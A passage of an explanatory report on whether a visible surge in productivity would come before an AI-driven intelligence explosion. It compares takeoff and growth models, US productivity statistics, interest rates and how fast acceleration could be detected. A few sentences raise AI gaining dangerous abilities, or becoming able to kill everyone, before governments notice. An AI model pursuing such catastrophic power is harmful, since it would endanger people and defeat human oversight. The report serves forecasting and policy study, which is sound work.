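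The time between the surge and the explosion depends heavily on how much more effective compute the explosion requires. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence for these figures is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a factor of only about 100.

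He first worked out how long takeoff would last if AI gave no help. Effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gave twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution cut this to five.

Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median fell to 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years among runs that reached full automation by 2100. After allowing for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps and delays, he kept a median of three years but widened the range to between four months and twenty years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AI matched human professionals at all cognitive tasks, unless people deliberately slowed down.

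A good objection to such short estimates, which Davidson lists, is that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts. One possible answer is that investment in those programs grew more slowly and AI did not help to develop them.

His simulations also give the doubling time of world output at several dates before AI could do all cognitive tasks. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

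| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of world output | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | about 170% |

Growth would pass 10% about four and a half years before the end. But the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as it is available, so Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high. He was also unsure how smooth the acceleration would be. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he estimated a more than 20% chance that one doubling of output would take less than an eighth as long as the doubling before it.

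Some of Davidson's inputs are out of date. He assumed that software efficiency was doubling every 2.5 years, whereas Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 4.5 months. His assumptions about spending and chips imply that the world's computing power would double about every 18 months once investors recognised AI's potential. But Davidson and colleagues report that the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

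At these newer rates, effective compute grows about 21-fold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes three years instead of eight, even without further acceleration. This calculation assumes the largest training run grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. It also uses the same 10,000-fold gap, which is still a guess.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also connects AI investment to the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Part of this compute trains AI to do more tasks, and the rest runs AI workers. The AI workers raise output, and the economy reinvests some of the gain in AI.

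GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how it determines investment. Davidson assumed how fast spending would rise once AI could do about 6% of tasks. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses the investment that gives a typical household the best lifetime of consumption. Because the planner foresees the benefits of automation, it spends heavily before AI brings in much revenue.

Epoch AI found that automation raised growth to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year, and that the gains arrived over roughly a decade. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that, with their model's default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% required AI to do roughly 50–70%.

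They then added three obstacles. Developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much work AI could ever do, and workers whose tasks AI took over could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

These results support a surge before full automation, but the dates are not credible. The default settings gave 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. The model's planner also invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was for $500 billion. The model's high growth depends partly on this investment. If the world invests less, AI might still automate 30% of tasks, but more slowly and with less growth along the way.

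*GATE* leaves out important influences on growth. It doesn't model robots, and it assumes that software alone can replace people even at physical work, which exaggerates growth. It also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make growth faster. Epoch AI said in its *Epoch impact report 2025* that the model still needed calibrating against real-world data.

GATE is a poor test of whether an explosion could precede a productivity surge, because the model practically excludes an explosion without a surge. Research in the model depends on how much money the economy spends on it, so copies of an AI cannot simply start improving their own software. Potlogea and Ho found that GATE could produce a software explosion only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

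### A software-only explosion

Forethought's estimates cover automated AI research, which GATE leaves out. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automating this research would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten.

Every year in recent years, better software has roughly tripled the number of AI models that the same chips can run. At that rate, three years of progress would turn 10 million AI workers into 270 million. Ten years would multiply the number by about 59,000, if the trend could continue that long.

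Forethought argues that even with fixed computing power, the first AI able to do all AI research could produce much better systems within months. Better algorithms could also shorten the training runs that would otherwise slow progress.

This calculation does not include output, so the explosion could come before the surge. 80,000 Hours cites another Forethought estimate, that a century of technological progress could then take less than ten years. If technological progress normally raises output per person by 2% a year, fitting a century of it into ten years would mean a surge in growth to about 22% a year.

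### Would a year of 10% growth come first?

The models are easiest to compare on whether world output would grow by more than 10% for a full year before AI could do all AI research.

| Model | Would the year of 10% growth come first? |
| --- | --- |
| Davidson (2023) | Yes, unless AI research is automated years before other work or firms adopt AI slowly |
| GATE | Probably, unless AI research is among the first tasks that AI can do |
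| Forethought's software-only explosion | Not necessarily, because the explosion does not depend on output |

The interval depends most on how quickly firms deploy AI. In Davidson's model, growth passes 10% about four and a half years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, so a full year of such growth ends about three and a half years before then. If AI masters its own research two years before other work, the surge comes first, but if firms also take two years to adopt AI, that year of growth ends only after AI has mastered its own research.

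Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than in products sold to the public, which are slowed by regulation and customers' distrust. He thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to kill everyone could be many years shorter than the model suggests, and that AI might even be able to kill everyone first. The model's high growth rates are therefore weak evidence that people would see a surge first.

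How easily some tasks substitute for others also matters. If AI takes over 20% of tasks and people move to the other 80%, output rises by a quarter as long as AI keeps pace with them on its tasks. If many more AI workers do those tasks than people did, they can produce much more. Davidson's best guess is that output could then rise by at most 95%, because the tasks still done by people would limit the gain. The table spreads these increases over different adoption periods and adds ordinary growth of 3% a year.

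| Time firms take to automate 20% of tasks | Growth per year if output gains 25% | Growth per year if output gains 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 15% | 44% |
| 3 years | 11% | 29% |
| 5 years | 8% | 18% |
| 10 years | 5% | 10% |

The same automation can therefore produce a dramatic surge or a modest improvement. The calculation also leaves out machines and buildings, and including them would probably reduce the gains. Davidson roughly guessed that unlimited AI workers with no extra physical capital would raise output about sixfold but speed up computer hardware research about a hundredfold, which again favours an explosion before a surge.

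RAND, an American research organisation, got much smaller effects from another growth model. Compared with AI that only assists people, AI that can completely replace them raised annual GDP growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. Average growth would then exceed 10% only if assistive AI had already raised it above about 6%, so even fully autonomous AI might not produce a surge.

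More investment does not settle the order by itself, because the money can go either to running existing AI for customers or to research.

In one illustrative case from Davidson and colleagues' 2026 growth model, AI does all software research and a small share of other work, and output becomes infinite within six years. That calculation ignores bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot do. If the feedback were barely strong enough for an explosion, the same process could take many decades. The six years begin after AI has taken over software research, so they measure how long output might lag behind an explosion, not how much warning people would have before one.

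Other recent models focus on AI's abilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will do all coding and when AI will become superintelligent. It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then. If the later date is right, firms will have more time to benefit from weaker AI.

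METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. If METR's date is right, world growth would have to pass 10% by about 2031 for a full year of such growth to come before almost all AI research was automated. Both dates are uncertain. METR points out that changing the larger model's assumption about whether AI's time horizon grows super-exponentially could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

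### What the interval would be worth

A longer interval would give governments and companies evidence while they still had time to act on it. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that safety researchers could study systems that resembled the most dangerous ones but could not yet cause a catastrophe. It would also be harder for one company or country to gain overwhelming power, because others would have longer to catch up.

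Davidson's median estimate for takeoff is three years, which is shorter than a US presidential term. Much of that time could pass before officials agreed that the surge was real, and he warns that economic signs may appear long after AI has gained dangerous abilities. Governments would get more warning if they also tracked the abilities of AI systems still inside the companies developing them.

A surge would also pay for faster AI development. 80,000 Hours describes a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of an office worker. If it could earn $20 or $200 an hour, companies would have a strong reason to buy more chips and build more factories. Leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold.

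Better chips would multiply the effect of this spending. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had been followed by about five doublings in the computation a dollar could buy. If that continued, a surge that doubled cumulative spending would let a dollar buy about 32 times as much computation. New factories would still take time to build, and chips may not keep improving at that rate.

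This feedback also limits the extra time a slow takeoff provides. Davidson estimated that AI's contributions to research and output before full automation would make full automation arrive about six years sooner. If he is right, earlier economic benefits would give people more warning but leave less time before AI could do everything.

Policy could change the length of the interval. *GATE* lets users simulate a cap on large training runs or a tax on hardware. A cap would mainly delay the explosion, while a tax on all chips would also slow the surge.

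## What productivity statistics show, and what they could show

A productivity surge gives warning only if people notice it in time. The United States is the obvious country to watch, because many leading AI companies are there and the government publishes output per hour every quarter. American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but far too slowly to count as a surge.

### The figures for 2026

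Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a preliminary government estimate reported by the news agency ANI (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7%, while hours worked barely changed. An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Productivity rose 2.1% over the past four quarters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

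Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. It grew faster during the internet boom, averaging 2.9% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to Mint.

| Period or benchmark | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US productivity, 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| US productivity since late 2019 | 2.2% | 32 years |
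| US productivity, 1995–2004 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Output doubling in eight years | 9% | 8 years |
| Output doubling in four years | 19% | 4 years |

The last two rows come from Christiano's test, which concerns world output. Comparing them with productivity growth is still fair, because output and productivity grow at nearly the same rate when hours worked are flat. Growth has risen by 0.7 percentage points since the previous business cycle, and it would have to rise by about 17 more points to double output in four years.

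Productivity growth also has not been rising as more firms adopt AI. According to CME Group's page on US productivity and costs, growth was 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, and the latest four-quarter figure is slightly lower still.

Labour's share of output has changed more noticeably, falling to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose by 1.0%, about half as fast as output per hour. Labour's share would fall if machines were replacing workers, but it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

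### Revisions and AI's part

Quarterly figures move around a lot, and statisticians often revise them by as much as AI's likely effect.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate of annual rate | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The cut for early 2026 came mainly from weaker output (Quartz, 2026). Revisions to hours can matter just as much. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left its output estimates unchanged. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That release therefore accounted for more than 25% of the apparent acceleration since the last cycle.

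The latest figure may also rise. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If it raised its estimate of business output growth by the same amount, productivity growth would be about 4.5% for the quarter but would only rise to about 2.3% over the year.

A single quarter of strong productivity growth means little. US productivity was then estimated to have grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* advises caution for this reason, though it notes that growth had been fairly firm since late 2022.

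ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but firms could hardly have reorganised around it within months. Goldman Sachs found the productivity pickup concentrated in technology, research, engineering and consulting, and in the fastest-growing companies, according to a 2025 article in Mint. Those industries have some of the best uses for AI, but Goldman thought it was probably premature to credit AI with all of the acceleration. Mint adds that language models build on earlier investments in cloud computing, software and machine learning.

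The rise in productivity may have other causes. Reuters reported that trade and immigration policy had reduced both the demand for workers and their supply. The economy added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, after 2.0 million in 2024. If firms meet rising demand without hiring, output per hour goes up whether or not they use AI. Building data centres also raises output before anyone does useful work with them, and an economist at Citigroup thought this spending was the main way AI had boosted GDP by autumn 2025.

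None of these analyses isolates AI's contribution. Citigroup estimated that AI might eventually add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Added to the 1.5% growth of 2007–2019, that would give 2.0% to 3.0%, so even the high estimate would only roughly match growth during the internet boom.

### Why faster work adds so little

Estimates like Citigroup's come from multiplying the share of work AI affects by the time it saves. Suppose AI makes workers twice as fast at tasks that took a tenth of their hours. They save 5% of their time, so output per hour rises by about 5.3%. If the change takes five years, productivity growth is about one percentage point higher during those years and then returns to its old rate. Growth stays high only if AI keeps taking on more work or keeps getting faster at it.

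The gain can also be smaller for the finished product than for the task. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, and extra software adds little to the value of output if people don't use it. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. This is only an illustration, because 180% was the largest effect and writing more code is not the same as writing it faster.

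Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. The economy as a whole grew far more slowly, because a sector's effect on total growth depends on how much people spend on it.

If productivity rises by 20% a year in an information sector and by 1% everywhere else, and people spend a tenth of their money on information, total productivity grows by 2.9% a year. As information gets cheaper, people may buy more of it but spend less on it overall. If its share of spending falls to 5%, total productivity growth falls to about 2%, even though the technology is still improving at the same rate. If its share rises to half, total productivity growth reaches 10.5%.

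Nordhaus looked for this effect in 89 categories of American consumer spending, using data from 1929 onwards. Categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods were a partial exception. Their prices fell and their combined share rose, but the pattern was too inconsistent across the six information categories to suggest that cheaper information would come to dominate consumer spending.

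### The productivity J-curve

Output can even fall at first. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it has to retrain staff, reorganise work and collect data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but mostly do not count the result as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

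If a firm whose 100 employees make 100 units a day moves five of them from production to redesigning the work, output falls to 95 units and measured productivity drops by 5%. When the redesign is finished, all 100 employees return to production and make 110 units a day. Measured productivity then rises by 16%, although the new method is only 10% better than the old one. The statistics understate progress while the firm is investing and overstate it afterwards.

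Electricity and computers took decades to transform business, so AI's dip could last for years. The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation could easily fall within that dip. A J-curve would therefore make it more likely that an intelligence explosion came before a visible surge in productivity.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation of weak productivity growth, but it is too easy to apply after the fact, because productivity is disappointing both before a boom and when a technology does not work. Better evidence would come from data on firms, such as how much time their staff spend redesigning work and whether early adopters have started to outperform other firms.

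### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also asked what national statistics should look like if the economy were heading for explosive growth. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity, so his definition does not require anything to become infinite. His threshold is close to the 19% in Christiano's test.

In his main model, "information capital" such as computers and software improves quickly while the number of workers grows slowly. The outcome depends on how easily the capital can replace labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce labour holds the economy back and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, information capital takes over more and more of production, and because the economy also produces that capital, growth keeps speeding up.

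Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improved by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose extremely fast because output became enormous, even though labour received only a tiny share of it. In the limit of this model, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so output is finite at every date.

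He derived five tests from the model and added a sixth for errors in measurement. His data mostly ended between 2012 and 2015.

1. Capital must replace labour easily, with an elasticity above 1. Estimates for the whole economy were close to 1, and the data could not settle which side of it they fell on. Nordhaus called the result ambiguous.
2. Productivity growth must rise. Growth in total factor productivity had instead peaked in the 1950s, and it averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. The result was negative.
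3. Capital must receive a growing share of income. Its share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, so the result was positive.
4. The stock of capital must grow faster and faster relative to output. It had shrunk slowly relative to output since 1960, because information capital was too small a part of the total. The result was negative.
5. Information capital must become a larger part of all capital. It had, mainly because of intellectual property, although the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen. The result was positive.
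6. If statisticians are missing the gains from information technology, productivity should be accelerating in the industries that use it. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration of this kind, so the result was negative.

The last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official figures missed much of what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus agreed that the figures understated growth in some products, such as mobile phones, but replied that if better software helps a car factory, statisticians can count the extra cars even if they misjudge the software. This reply works less well for things that people use directly. If a household gets free tax advice from a chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, measured output falls by $300 although the household is no worse off.

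In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed about 80%. Nordhaus extended the recent trend and found that the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. For the fifth test, he found that information capital would not reach 80% of all capital within a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The 2026 figures allow a rough update of two tests. Labour productivity growth has picked up since 2019, so the second test looks a little less negative, though growth is still slower than during the internet boom. The third test uses capital's share of income, which Nordhaus defined as everything that does not go to labour. That share is now 47%. At his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, in the late 2090s, which is close to the date he projected.

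The date should not reassure anyone much, because it comes from drawing a straight line through a process that might accelerate. In a standard model with a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to

(effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ).

Going from 47% to 80% means raising that ratio about 4.5-fold. With Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker must rise about 1,900-fold. That takes 54 years at 15% growth a year, but only 11 years if effective capital doubles every year. People disagree about whether AI will speed up growth in effective capital that much.

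The tests also cover the whole economy, so they could detect a productivity surge, but an AI company could automate its own research without much effect on national income shares. The third test is weak evidence even of a surge, because capital's share includes depreciation, some income of the self-employed and other items that have little to do with computers.

### What long-term interest rates would show

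All these statistics describe the past. Interest rates also reflect what investors expect, so they might move before output does.

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then demand a higher return. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θg,

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% goes with an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% goes with a rate of 21%.

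Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. They noted that fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they do not expect to survive. High long-term rates would therefore be a sign that investors expected explosive growth or disaster, but would not show which.

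Rates would react much less if investors were unsure whether a boom was coming. Suppose a boom with 20% growth might begin in ten years, and growth will otherwise stay at 2%. The table gives the yearly return on a 30-year inflation-protected bond, using the same values of ρ and θ.

| Investors' probability of the boom | Return on the bond |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
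| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

A bond is worth most to people if they stay relatively poor, so that possibility largely determines its price until investors are nearly certain of explosive growth. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only about a third of a percentage point to interest rates, which is easy to confuse with the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth soon, but they are weak evidence of whether investors take a modest chance of it seriously, and investors could be wrong in any case.

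### How soon acceleration could be detected

A large surge in productivity would be obvious almost at once, but a small one could take decades to confirm. The six quarterly growth rates from spring 2025 to summer 2026 range from 0.3% to 5.2%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If each quarter is independent, and an observer accepts a 5% chance of error either way, the number of quarters needed to detect a rise of d percentage points is about

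(2 × 1.645 × 1.7 / d)².

| Rise in yearly productivity growth | Time needed to detect it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 31 years |
| 0.7 points | 16 years |
| 1.5 points | 3.5 years |
| 3 points | 1 year |
| 8 points | one quarter |

Six quarters are too few to measure the noise well, so these times are rough estimates. They still explain why economists can't yet say how much AI contributes. Most of the effects that Citigroup considered plausible would take longer to confirm than an entire software explosion might last.

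Someone who could watch AI research directly would do better. Li and colleagues' ideal observer needs about 45 improvements of 5% each to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. This observer also knows in advance by what percentage each improvement would raise the rate of progress, and decides once, after a fixed number of improvements. The number needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3).

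For a 5% chance of error either way, z is 1.645 and the numerator is 3.19. The quantity ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. It equals e × ln(1 + h), where h is the size of an improvement and e is the exponent from the hyperbolic growth equation, which Li and colleagues set at 0.39.

If each improvement makes software 10% better, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.037. The formula then gives 3.19 / 0.111 ≈ 29 improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30. The formula is an approximation for small improvements and is less accurate for large ones.

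| Size of each improvement | Number needed, by the formula | Exact number | Gain in software by then | Average time passed | Average time left before the singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 8 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| tenfold | 3–4 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

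Acceleration is easier to detect when progress comes in many small steps, because the observer gets more information from the same amount of progress. If progress comes in a few big jumps, the evidence arrives when the process is nearly over.

A real observer would be slower, because outsiders see model releases and benchmark scores and do not know the starting rate exactly. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know that rate would need about 1.59 times as many improvements. With 10% improvements, the observer would need about 48. By then software would be almost a hundred times as efficient, and only about three months would remain. If the observer also did not know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements would be enough in every case, because very weak acceleration looks just like steady growth.

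Early detection may not leave enough time either. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready before the model's singularity. If each improvement doubles software quality, Li and colleagues calculate that the government must start preparing while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. In their illustration, doublings take 4.5 months at the outset, so even starting then would be too late.

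These results assume that growth follows one of two known curves. Ord makes a more basic objection: no finite set of measurements can establish whether growth is heading for a singularity, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course. Two kinds of software could improve along the same hyperbola until they were a thousand times as efficient as today, and then one could continue along it while the other settled into exponential growth. No measurement made before that point could tell them apart. Weak returns now could also give way to much stronger ones later.

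Ord would still count accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns as some against it. He also recommends looking at how the returns are changing, and at how far and how quickly the generation time could fall. Near the boundary between the two kinds of growth, small errors in any of these measurements could reverse the forecast.
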